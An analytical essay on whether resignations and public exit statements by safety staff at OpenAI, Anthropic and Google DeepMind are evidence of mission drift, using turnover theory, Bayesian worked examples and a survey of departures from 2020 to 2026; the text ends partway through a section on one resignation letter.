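# Safety-staff departures and exit statements as evidence of mission drift at AI labs

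## Safety staff, mission drift and the records that departures leave

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and all three say they do it to benefit humanity. Since 2020, a fair number of the employees responsible for keeping those systems from causing harm have left, some with public warnings. Outside observers have often taken these departures as a sign that a company is giving up its purpose for revenue or speed. That inference is plausible but needs checking, because people also leave jobs when they are tired, newly rich or in conflict with a colleague.

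### Two departures

In a year-end notice, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. He and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. The notice contained no complaints. Amodei had told coworkers that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. The project became Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and is now OpenAI's chief rival.

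The reasons reported later were mixed. Amodei wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of both companies for a longer account, republished by To Vima in 2026. They describe real worry about safety alongside years of fighting over power and credit. In 2017 Amodei considered quitting because Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, had suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. He was also angry that he hadn't been told about an upcoming meeting that Brockman and Sam Altman, later the chief executive, were to have with Barack Obama. When Altman came to his house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and that he couldn't work with Brockman.

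During his last weeks at OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two types. He classed OpenAI as a "market" company, one that hopes to do good by building and selling products. "Public-good" companies would do safety research and deal with the dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. Weeks later he left, along with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen others.

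Outsiders quickly drew conclusions from the departures. In *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that the exits made them "update towards OpenAI having more of a negative impact" on AI risk. The commenter was most uncertain about whether Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), would stay. Christiano then left too. Someone else pointed out that Jan Leike had just joined to lead the alignment team, which a list of departures alone would not show.

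Almost six years later, Anthropic itself came under suspicion. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying "Neither company is acting responsibly", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. His statement was awkward for Anthropic, which, as Huamani (2026) noted in *'Gambling with our lives'*, had presented itself as the more responsible lab since its founders left OpenAI.

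### What the companies say they are for

OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The company's charter has long included the words "benefits all of humanity", but the wording is new in its tax filings, where American nonprofits must describe their mission every year. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the filings for 2016 to 2024. In those for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI promised AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 filing omits both the word "safely" and the clause about financial return.

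In The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, interprets the change in OpenAI's mission statement as a sign that the company now ranks profit above safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the words changed "to serve the same goal". Willison's comparison of the filings shows that "safely" was only added in 2022, which makes its removal somewhat weaker evidence, although every earlier filing mentioned "safe AI technology". The removal of the clause about financial return seems to be stronger evidence, because OpenAI was restructuring at the time and the nonprofit ended up with a 26% stake in the business.

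Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives that benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good. The clause has barely changed since 2021, when, according to a follow-up post by Willison (2026), it referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" instead.

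Google DeepMind's stated mission, on the web page *Finding humour in AI*, is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". It is part of Google and describes itself as a merger of DeepMind and Google Brain. Brain started in 2011 partly to explore how AI could transform Google's products. Because commercial work was part of Brain's purpose from the start, an increase in it is harder to call a betrayal at Google DeepMind than at a company that began as a nonprofit.

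All of these sentences are very broad. Almost any popular product can pass as benefiting humanity, and a company can completely change its conduct without changing the wording. Mission drift is therefore more usefully defined by conduct, as a sustained shift of an organisation's money, staff and decisions away from its stated purpose, usually towards commercial aims. One rushed launch is not a sustained shift, and anyone alleging drift needs to establish what the company used to do and when it stopped.

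Drift in this sense isn't necessarily bad, either. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun think the concern with AI as a threat to humanity is overhyped. Someone who agrees with them could accept that OpenAI has drifted away from that concern and be glad of it.

### Who counts as safety staff

Safety staff are employees whose main work is to reduce harm from AI systems, through research, evaluation, safeguards or policy. They are likely to notice drift early, partly because they know how much computing power their projects get, whether anyone waits for their tests before a launch, and what the company lets them publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman about a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI, which no outsider could have observed directly.

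The other reason is that many of them took the job because of the lab's mission. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, the policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote that its nonprofit status had been "part of what attracted me"; *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* reproduces the comment. He came to accept the change at the time, partly because so many colleagues had already raised the same worry, and stayed another five years. People like him watch for the mission drift that outsiders want to know about, but they may also be quicker than most to see an ordinary business decision as a betrayal.

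Counts of safety-staff departures depend on who qualifies as safety staff, and the category has no clear boundary. Commenters in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* named at least a dozen people who left OpenAI around the start of 2021. Only about two were clear-cut safety researchers: Christiano, and Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks. Including policy staff adds Jack Clark, Amanda Askell and Daniela Amodei, who was by then responsible for both safety and policy, for a total of five. Most of the others, including Dario Amodei, had been building language models such as GPT-3, and they belong on the list only if it includes anyone who cared about safety, whatever their job.

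Safety staff now fall into more categories than they did then. Trust-and-safety staff deal with the misuse of products already on sale. Preparedness staff, as OpenAI calls them, assess whether its newest models could contribute to a catastrophe. Kokotajlo's widely quoted count of about 30 people covered AGI safety and left out those working on the safety of current models. The departure rate depends on which groups are counted. In a hypothetical lab where 15 of 30 long-term researchers leave in a year, the loss is 50%. If the count also includes 70 trust-and-safety and preparedness staff, of whom 5 leave, the loss is 20%. Both figures are correct, so a headline could use either.

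(Coxon, incidentally, worked on training models. Under the definition used here the most widely read resignation of 2026 wasn't a safety departure at all.)

### Three complaints that press coverage merges

Only some of the people who leave in protest allege drift. Kokotajlo did, telling Goldman that OpenAI's conduct was in some sense "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". The plan was to evaluate long-term risks, get companies to commit to responses, and use the results as a template for regulation. Because he specified the plan and its date, others can check his claim that OpenAI departed from it.

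A different complaint is that the purpose was mistaken from the start. Critics might argue that nobody should be trying to build AGI, or that it was always a bad idea for a cautious company to race to the frontier on the theory that less cautious ones would otherwise get there first. A company could follow such a purpose faithfully and still deserve this criticism, so whether it drifted from its mission is irrelevant to the complaint.

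Another complaint is that the whole industry is reckless, mostly because each company is afraid of the others. This is little evidence of how any particular company has changed. The remedy would also be different, such as binding rules for every company, whereas a company that has drifted might only need a better board.

Coxon's statement belongs mainly with these last two complaints. In the words Nolan quotes, OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks and are "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible. That is a grave charge, but if anything it describes Anthropic acting on its founding theory. To allege drift, one would have to show that Anthropic once held back from the race and then stopped holding back.

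Amodei's 2020 memo is more ambiguous. It sorts companies into types, which sounds like a disagreement about what an AI company should be. But OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit and launched its first commercial product only that year, so calling it a market company was at least close to saying that it had changed into one.

### The records that departures leave

A departure can leave several kinds of evidence behind, and they are good for different things:

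- Exit statements, the public explanations that people give when they leave or afterwards, show what the person objected to and sometimes point to a decision that others can check.
- Headcounts of a team at two dates show whether it shrank, though they don't explain why.
- Profile data, mainly the job dates that people enter on LinkedIn, show how long whole groups of hires stay, including those who go without a word.
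- Contracts show which statements might be missing, for example where a non-disparagement agreement forbids someone to criticise the company even truthfully.

The 2020 split shows why one kind of record isn't enough. OpenAI's notice named only one person, an executive who appeared to be leaving on good terms. LessWrong commenters found others in Twitter announcements, then used LinkedIn to date three more exits: Daniela Amodei's in December, Nicholas Joseph's in January and Askell's in February.

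### How employee equity works

Money affects when people leave, and possibly whether they talk. AI companies pay their staff partly in equity. This can take the form of shares, options to buy shares at a fixed price, or claims on future profits, which OpenAI granted for years as "profit participation units". Equity vests, meaning that employees earn it gradually. A common schedule in Silicon Valley is four years, with nothing earned in the first. Someone who quits normally keeps what has vested and loses the rest. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon resigned two months before his stock options would have vested.

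Vested shares in a private company are still hard to sell because they have no public market. Sometimes the company arranges a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees at a set price. Otherwise, staff wait for an initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Even then, most must wait until the end of a lock-up, a period after the listing when existing holders may not sell freely.

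Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and at the offer price of $83 its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion, or an average of roughly $44 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*. Holdings varied widely, and at least 400 early hires held $100 million or more. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and another 35% becomes eligible after the company reports its 2026 earnings. The first-day cap also covered former staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), so employees could not avoid it by quitting before the listing. The filing put the maximum for that group, which also includes consultants and nonfounder directors and officers, at 316 million shares, worth about $26 billion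 at the offer price.

OpenAI was still preparing its own public offering in September 2026, and the date was slipping towards 2027. Google DeepMind's parent company has traded publicly since 2004, so DeepMind staff can sell their vested shares in it without waiting for a listing.

These differences affect what exit counts show. Unvested equity gives employees a reason to stay, and a tender offer or a listing can lead many to leave at once, whatever is happening to the mission. Palazzolo raised this possibility on the day Anthropic went public, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* If a cluster of safety researchers leaves Anthropic in 2027, it will be hard to draw conclusions without knowing how many engineers and salespeople left in the same months.

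## When a departure should change an observer's mind

A resignation is evidence of mission drift only if it is more likely at a company that is drifting than at one that isn't. If safety researchers quit both at the same rate, their departures would not be evidence of drift, however bitter their exit statements. So a count of exits isn't much use without some idea of why people leave organisations, and when they stay and argue instead.

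### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of that choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm or an association gets worse, its customers or members can leave (which he called exit) or complain and try to change it (voice).

Easy exit can weaken voice. One of Hirschman's main examples was Nigeria's railways, which kept performing badly even though trucks competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, were the first to switch to trucks. Public money made up for the lost revenue, so the railway's managers lost their most troublesome critics with little financial pain. Hirschman thought state schools suffered in a similar way when the most demanding parents moved their children to private ones.

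If that is right, departures can cause drift as well as reveal it. For example, a lab might shorten its safety testing, and three researchers who object might leave for a rival. The next launch could then go ahead without anyone arguing for the longer tests. An outsider who later finds that standards have fallen would be right to see the three exits as an early warning, but the exits would also be part of the reason standards fell.

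Loyalty matters in Hirschman's account because it keeps people in an organization long enough to try voice. He thought voice worked best when leaving was possible but not too easy, since managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave.

He also described people who stay because leaving wouldn't protect them. Unlike a customer who switches to another brand of toaster, an official who resigns is still affected by the government's foreign policy. Some American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War stayed in the Johnson administration because they believed they could still prevent something worse, and that reason seemed stronger as the policy became more dangerous. A researcher who thinks their lab might cause a catastrophe is in much the same position. Some of the most worried people may therefore be the last to leave, so a lack of departures is less reassuring than it looks.

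Hirschman later thought he had underrated voice. In a further essay, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he wrote that he had assumed exit generally involved no sacrifice unless the person felt loyal, while voice required time, effort and perhaps money. But the effort of voice can become a benefit, for instance when people find it rewarding to take part in a cause. His original assumptions don't fit AI labs very well either. A researcher who quits can forfeit a fortune in unvested equity, and some safety researchers probably enjoy arguing about safety. Both favour voice, so a resignation may come after months of internal objection that no outsider saw.

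The number of alternatives matters too. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) built a formal model in which customers are more likely to use voice in markets dominated by a few firms, and tested it on tweets to major American airlines. The finding applies only loosely to employees, but just a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so someone determined to work on the safety of those models has few other places to go. When a new lab opens, exits from the older ones might rise even though nothing about them has changed.

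### What sets off a resignation

For a long time, researchers mostly explained quitting by dissatisfaction. They thought people gradually get unhappy, look around, and leave when they find something better. But management researchers Thomas Lee and Terence Mitchell found that knowing how satisfied a former employee had been gave them only about a one-in-ten chance of knowing why that person had left, according to University of Washington Magazine's *2 uw professors changed the way we look at workplace turnover*.

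Lee and Mitchell (1994), in *An Alternative Approach*, proposed four paths to quitting. Several begin with a shock, an event that makes someone start to think about leaving. *Pushed, Pulled, and Jolted*, from Porchlight, quotes a definition under which a shock can be "any expected or unexpected change" that jolts a person out of a steady state. People then compare the job with their principles, their goals, and their plans for reaching those goals, which the theory calls images. They may leave if the job clashes badly enough with any of these.

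A later version of the model, which Morrell, Loan-Clarke and colleagues, in *Mapping the decision to quit*, describe in detail, splits one of the paths in two. The resulting routes out are:

- A shock sets off a plan that the person already had, such as quitting if a promotion falls through.
- A shock causes such a severe clash that the person quits without looking for another job.
- A shock causes a clash and then dissatisfaction, and the person searches or weighs alternatives and leaves with a likely offer.
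- There is no shock, but the job gradually stops fitting and the person leaves with nothing lined up.
- There is no shock, the job gradually stops fitting, and the person finds something else before leaving.

How well this model describes real departures seems to depend on the profession. Lee and his colleagues could fit 212 of 229 American accountants into one of the five routes. Morrell and colleagues could not fit 81 of 352 nurses who had left jobs in Britain's National Health Service. Information technology staff are probably the closest match to AI researchers, and in one test the model captured only 12% of those who left. *A necessary clarification of the unfolding model of voluntary turnover* reports this result and attributes some of the poor fit to unclear rules for sorting people.

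The basic idea of a shock has held up better than the full set of routes. Holtom and Inderrieden (2006) cite a study across several industries in which a shock, rather than accumulated dissatisfaction, immediately preceded more than 60% of voluntary departures. Of the 271 nurses Morrell and colleagues could classify, 117 reported a shock. All these studies asked people to explain their decision after making it, so the explanations may be tidier than the decisions were.

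A clash of values can occur without drift. It can happen because the company changed, because the employee changed, perhaps by growing more worried about AI, or because the employee only now found out how the company had always worked. Sometimes the clash has little to do with the employer. One nurse loved her job and wrote that "the only reason for leaving was to move, I missed the sea". Her case counts as a clash in this theory because the job's location conflicted with her personal goals.

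A shock can also be good news. Lee and his colleagues counted unsolicited job offers as possible shocks. Morrell and colleagues dropped the question about such offers because British nurses rarely got them, but AI researchers get many.

The nursing data give some reason to doubt that an abrupt resignation, with no new job lined up, is the clearest sign of a quarrel with the company. When a shock made nurses dissatisfied and they then left for a new job, the shock was more likely to concern work than the shocks behind other departures, which were more often personal. A researcher appalled by a product launch might well spend months interviewing elsewhere, then leave with a polite note and a new employer.

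### A worked example

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of drift are the probability that the company is drifting divided by the probability that it isn't, and the rule is:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if drift is happening than if it is not.

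The numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. An observer starts by thinking there is a 30% chance that a company is drifting, so the odds are 3 to 7. In any given year, the probability that at least one member of the safety staff leaves with public criticism is 0.8 if the company is drifting and 0.4 if it isn't. A year with at least one such exit therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, which changes the odds to 6 to 7, or a probability of about 46%. The observer should be noticeably more worried but still think drift is slightly less likely than not.

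A year with no critical exit is also evidence. Its probability is 0.2 if the company is drifting and 0.6 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is one third. The odds of drift fall to 1 to 7, a probability of 12.5%. With these numbers, silence is stronger evidence than a critical statement, because a drifting company would rarely get through a year without one.

That changes if people aren't free to talk. Some companies have used non-disparagement agreements, and employees may also keep quiet to protect their careers or friendships. Suppose contracts suppress three quarters of critical statements, whether or not the company is drifting. The probability of a critical statement drops to 0.2 under drift and 0.1 without it. The ratio is still 2, so a critical statement still raises the observer's estimate from 30% to 46%. But silence now has a probability of 0.8 under drift and 0.9 without it,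 so it lowers the estimate only from 30% to about 28%.

The example assumes that contracts stop the same fraction of critics everywhere, which may well be false. Where speaking out carries a penalty, people with minor complaints have good reason to stay quiet, and those who speak anyway may have stronger reasons. If more critics accept the penalty at a drifting company, because what they have seen there is worse, the probability of a statement might be 0.3 at a drifting company and 0.1 at one that isn't drifting. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and one statement raises the estimate to 56%.

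A drifting company has more to hide, so it might write harsher contracts or enforce them more aggressively. If that left the probability of an exit statement at 0.1 whether or not the company had drifted, an observer would learn nothing about drift from hearing one.

| Assumption about speech | Chance of a statement if drifting | Chance if not drifting | Estimate after a statement | Estimate after silence |
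|---|---|---|---|---|
| People speak freely | 0.8 | 0.4 | 46% | 12.5% |
| Contracts stop three quarters of statements | 0.2 | 0.1 | 46% | 28% |
| Critics with graver reasons speak anyway | 0.3 | 0.1 | 56% | 25% |
| The drifting company suppresses more | 0.1 | 0.1 | 30% | 30% |

A sacrifice is also better evidence that someone is sincere than that they are right. Jacob Coxon forfeited his Anthropic options, which makes it hard to think he was only posing but doesn't show that he was right about the company. The same loss is easier to bear for someone who is already rich or has a rival venture to promote.

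Most commentary gives too little weight to the size of the safety staff. Suppose a company has 50 safety staff, and each has a 1% chance of leaving with public criticism in a given year if the company isn't drifting, or 3.2% if it is. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one critical exit is about 40% without drift and 80% with it, much as in the example. If the staff grows to 200 and the individual chances stay the same, at least one critical exit becomes 87% likely without drift and almost certain with it. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.15, so a critical exit would raise the observer's estimate of the probability of drift only from 30% to 33%.

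With a large staff, the number of critics is much more useful than whether there was one. The observer should expect about two critical exits a year from those 200 people if the company isn't drifting, and about six if it is. The big labs have grown a lot since 2020, so a single critic is weaker evidence of drift now than it was then.

### Who leaves, and who gets noticed

The probabilities in the example also depend on what kind of people the safety staff are, and they were never a random sample of employees. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that "the attributes of people" fundamentally determine how an organisation behaves (quoted in Jackson and Chung, 2008, *The People Make the Place Complicated*). In his attraction-selection-attrition model, people apply to organisations whose members resemble them, organisations hire those who seem to fit, and those who turn out not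 to fit leave. Over time the staff become more alike.

This sorting helps explain why safety staff may object to changes that others accept. If managers cut a six-week test to two weeks, a product manager might see a sensible saving where a safety researcher sees a broken promise. The safety researcher could be right. But staff who are quick to object will sometimes leave in protest from companies that aren't drifting, so their exits are weaker evidence of drift. If the chance of a critical exit were 0.9 under drift and 0.6 without it, one exit would raise the estimated probability of drift from 30% to only 39%. Silence from such a group would be more reassuring, lowering the estimate from 30% to about 10%.

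Some of these objections may also come from ordinary rivalry. Jackson and Chung point out that occupational groups inside a firm often fight over resources and status, and that researchers who measure only personality can mistake these fights for personality clashes. A safety team that quits after losing computing power to a product team might be reacting to drift, since a lasting shift of resources is part of the definition, or it might be reacting to the loss of a single budget round.

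People with good alternatives tend to leave first, and they aren't necessarily the people with the strongest objections. A famous researcher with mild doubts can find another job quickly, while a junior colleague with much graver doubts may stay for years because their visa depends on the job. In Morrell and colleagues' study, 339 of 352 nurses had an offer or a likely offer when they left. Departures therefore depend on the job market as well as the employer's conduct, and a wave of them might only mean that investors are putting a lot of money into new AI companies. Comparing safety staff departures with engineers' departures in the same months would help to distinguish the two causes.

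The press reports dramatic exits and mostly ignores the rest. Suppose 40 people leave a lab's safety teams over three years and four of them publish criticism. If newspapers cover all four critics and one of the other 36, then 80% of the departures readers hear about are protests, when the true share is 10%. This selective coverage distorts a reader's estimate of that share more than it distorts the answer to a narrow question, such as whether anyone spoke out at all. Estimating the share accurately requires a record that includes the people who left quietly, such as retention rates built from online profiles.

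Attrition can also fall after drift is complete, because the objectors have already left. Suppose a safety staff of 100 has 40 people who would object to a change of purpose and 60 who wouldn't much mind. Before the company drifts, 10% of each group leaves each year. Afterward, half of the remaining objectors leave each year, 10% of the non-objectors still leave, and the company replaces everyone who leaves with people who don't object.

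| Year | Objectors at start | Others at start | Departures during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drift | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| First year of drift | 40 | 60 | 26 |
| Second | 20 | 80 | 18 |
| Third | 10 | 90 | 14 |
| Fourth | 5 | 95 | 12 |

By the fourth year attrition is almost back to normal and the headcount hasn't changed, but the company never went back to its old purpose. Hardly anyone is left who would complain about it. Someone who began watching in the second year would have seen steady improvement, and staff survey results would probably have improved every year too. Schneider's model gives the same reason why long-serving employees tend to be happier with their jobs: the unhappy ones have already left.

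AURA Lab's *attraction selection attrition framework*, a university summary of the theory, applies it to online communities, whose character can become more fixed as some members quietly leave. It is less clear how strongly firms sort their staff in this way. In *Personality and Organizations* (1998), Schneider and three colleagues found that people within a firm tended to have similar personalities, as he had predicted. But *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no link between attrition and the similarity of personalities in an organisation, which is the step that matters most here.

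The evidence on who joins is also thin. *Do People Make the Place?* compared people who had job offers from the same two organisations but chose differently. The two groups differed in only one of the needs measured, the need for achievement. All of these studies concern general personality or motivation, whereas a safety researcher's disagreement is likely to be about what the company is for. That is a more specific reason to leave and could produce stronger sorting, but testing this would require data from the labs.

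### Several exits after one event

Under Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so five departures in a month can be more than five times as strong as evidence as one. If each exit had a ratio of 2 and all five were independent, the combined ratio would be 32, and an observer who started out thinking mission drift was 30% likely would end up at 93%.

But departures that follow the same event are not independent. Once one researcher has quit over the dismissal of a popular team leader, for example, others are more likely to quit whether or not the company is drifting. The ratio for a second exit should therefore compare its probability with and without drift, *given that the first has already happened*. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.75, the ratio is only 1.2. If the same goes for the third, fourth and fifth exits, the combined ratio for all five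 is about 4, and the observer ends up with a 64% probability of drift instead of 93%.

Exits can cluster for several reasons. Everyone on a team may experience the same shock, which needn't be about the mission (a tender offer, for example). A departure can also be a shock to colleagues who lose a friend or trusted manager. Morrell and colleagues asked nurses whether a colleague's leaving had influenced their own decision, and treated a yes as one sign that the person had followed a ready-made plan. And a group may leave in order to keep working together. The people who went with Dario Amodei around the end of 2020 were judging OpenAI but also choosing Amodei and a new project, so their exits don't count as a dozen separate judgments of OpenAI.

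The number of people who leave still matters. An event that drove out nine of the ten people who knew the details was probably more serious than one that drove out a single person, so an observer who can find out how many people knew should take that into account. Outsiders usually see only the departures and have to guess how many people knew. If nine people left and 300 knew, the other 291 had the same information and stayed, though some of them may have been waiting for their shares to vest.

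Departures are closer to independent evidence when the people worked on different teams, left in different years and object to different decisions. Even then, someone who resigns in 2026 has probably read what colleagues wrote when they resigned in 2024, and those statements may have influenced which decisions they object to.

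## What departing staff have said in public, 2020 to 2026

An exit statement is strong evidence of drift only if it would be unlikely to be true of a company that had kept to its purpose. A warning that AI could be catastrophic doesn't meet that test, because plenty of people at every major lab believe it, and some believed it before they joined. A complaint that a safety team couldn't get the computing power it needed comes closer to meeting it, and other people can check it.

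The group that left OpenAI around the end of 2020 published almost nothing of either sort. Critical statements became common only in 2024.

### Leike and Sutskever

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Both resigned in the same week in May 2024.

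Leike explained his resignation on X on May 17, the day after his last day at work. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote his now-famous line that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In the same thread, he wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He thought the company should give far more attention to work including security, monitoring and research on AI's effects on society.

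Leike's statement is probably the most useful of the famous exit statements to someone looking for drift. He was writing about his own employer and team, he described a change over time, and he complained about computing power, which can be measured. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so reporters could check his complaint against that figure. The rest of his thread is harder to check, because "safety culture" is a vague term and most team leaders think their own team should get more resources.

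Sam Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. The next day Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer reply on behalf of them both, in which he defended the company's record of releasing models safely and argued that nobody has a proven playbook for getting to AGI. Neither man addressed the complaint about computing power.

Within two weeks Leike had joined Anthropic to do similar work. He was willing to work for another company that trains the most capable models, so his quarrel was with how OpenAI was run, not with building AGI. A sceptic could object that his new employer benefits when people distrust OpenAI.

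In his farewell post, which Goldman and Kahn also quote, Sutskever expressed confidence that OpenAI's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial". If Leike's complaint counts as evidence of drift, this should count as weak evidence against it. It is weak because polite farewells are normal, and Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive six months earlier. A month after leaving, he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a lab that promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. That could be a judgment on commercial pressure at OpenAI, but he didn't present it as one.

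### Staff who wanted to work from outside

Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the month before. In his first public explanation, on LessWrong, he said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He gave more detail over the year, and by August he was telling Goldman about the abandoned 2022 plan. In between, he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising OpenAI, and he joined other current and former staff in an open letter asking AI companies to let employees raise concerns publicly. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI.

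Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI in October 2024 was much gentler. He had worked there for six years, most recently as senior adviser for AGI readiness, and he published a long post explaining why he left. Its most quoted line says that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. This is less damning in context, because Brundage added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find it controversial, and that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a different question.

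Brundage left mainly because he wanted independence. OpenAI reviews its employees' research before they publish it. Brundage had helped write the rules and thought some limits were reasonable, but he said "the constraints have become too much". He also felt he had already given the executives and the board much of the advice he had to give.

In his farewell message, Brundage told colleagues that OpenAI needed people who cared deeply about the mission, and that they had an obligation to speak up when they thought the company could do better. Some readers concluded that nobody had listened, which may be true, but he didn't write that. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision to leave and offered to help with his new work. He later started AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

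OpenAI disbanded its AGI readiness team as Brundage left. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher on the team, resigned about five weeks later. She wrote that she was unsettled by the changes of the past year and the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture, and that she could now pursue the mission better from outside. She named Brundage's exit and the end of the team as reasons, so the two resignations are not fully independent evidence. Campbell now helps run Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally.

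Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, also left in November 2024 but didn't discuss it publicly until late January. He then criticized the industry as a whole, writing on X that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and that a race to AGI was a very risky gamble. Nine months later, he made a much more specific criticism of OpenAI in the New York Times. Altman had announced that OpenAI had reduced the mental-health risks of ChatGPT enough to relax its restrictions, including those on erotica for adults. Adler, who had once led product safety there, argued that the public shouldn't take this claim on trust and that the company should publish regular figures to support it. Someone who had read only his January posts could have concluded that he had no particular criticism of OpenAI.

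### Objections to a single decision

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI on February 9, 2026, the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained her resignation in a New York Times essay two days later, objecting to the ads, which many users could see for themselves. She had spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models, and on some early safety policies, so she counts only partly as safety staff.

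She didn't oppose advertising as such, writing that AI is expensive to run and ads can help pay for it. But over several years, people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs about God, partly because they thought the chatbot had no hidden agenda. She argued that ads drawing on this "archive of human candor" could manipulate people in ways that nobody has the tools to understand, let alone prevent.

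In January, OpenAI had promised to label ads clearly, keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, and not show people's conversations to advertisers. It argued that ads would help more people use the product cheaply or for free. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow these rules but doubted that later ones would, because the company was creating strong financial incentives to break them. She cited Facebook, which once promised its users control over their data and a vote on its policies, and then let those promises erode. She suggested other ways to pay for free access, such as a surcharge on businesses that profit most from AI. If OpenAI ran ads, she wanted an independent body with binding power over the use of people's conversations.

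The two sides largely agreed on the facts but made different predictions about whether OpenAI would keep its rules once it depended on the money. Later observers can check which side was right.

As evidence of drift, OpenAI's decision to test ads matters more than Hitzig's resignation over it. Altman called ads a last resort in 2024, and OpenAI was testing them less than two years later. Both facts can be known without her resignation, so counting the ads and her departure as separate signs of drift would be mostly double counting. As an insider, she added her view that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. That is a serious criticism from a researcher, but it's too vague for anyone else to test.

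Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement to supply AI to the US Department of Defense. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and lethal autonomy without human authorisation, deserved more deliberation than they got. She then clarified that her main concern was governance, and that OpenAI had rushed out the announcement before defining the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That answers only part of her criticism, because an agreement with acceptable terms can still have been rushed.

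Kalinowski wasn't safety staff, and she said she had deep respect for Altman and the team, but her complaint was more precise than most of what safety researchers have published on leaving. The hurried contract would support a case for drift if OpenAI hurried several large decisions after years of making them more slowly.

### Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left the company on February 9, 2026. His resignation letter to colleagues, best known for the sentence "The world is in peril," quickly spread far beyond them.

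In *Why I Left Anthropic*, mrinank described a danger much wider than AI, "a whole series of interconnected crises", and worried that humanity's power was growing faster than its wisdom. He thanked Anthropic at length and praised its "willingness to make difficult decisions and stand for what is good". He said that in his two years there he had studied sycophancy (the tendency of AI systems to flatter their users), developed and deployed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and written one of the first safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). He hoped to take a poetry degree next.

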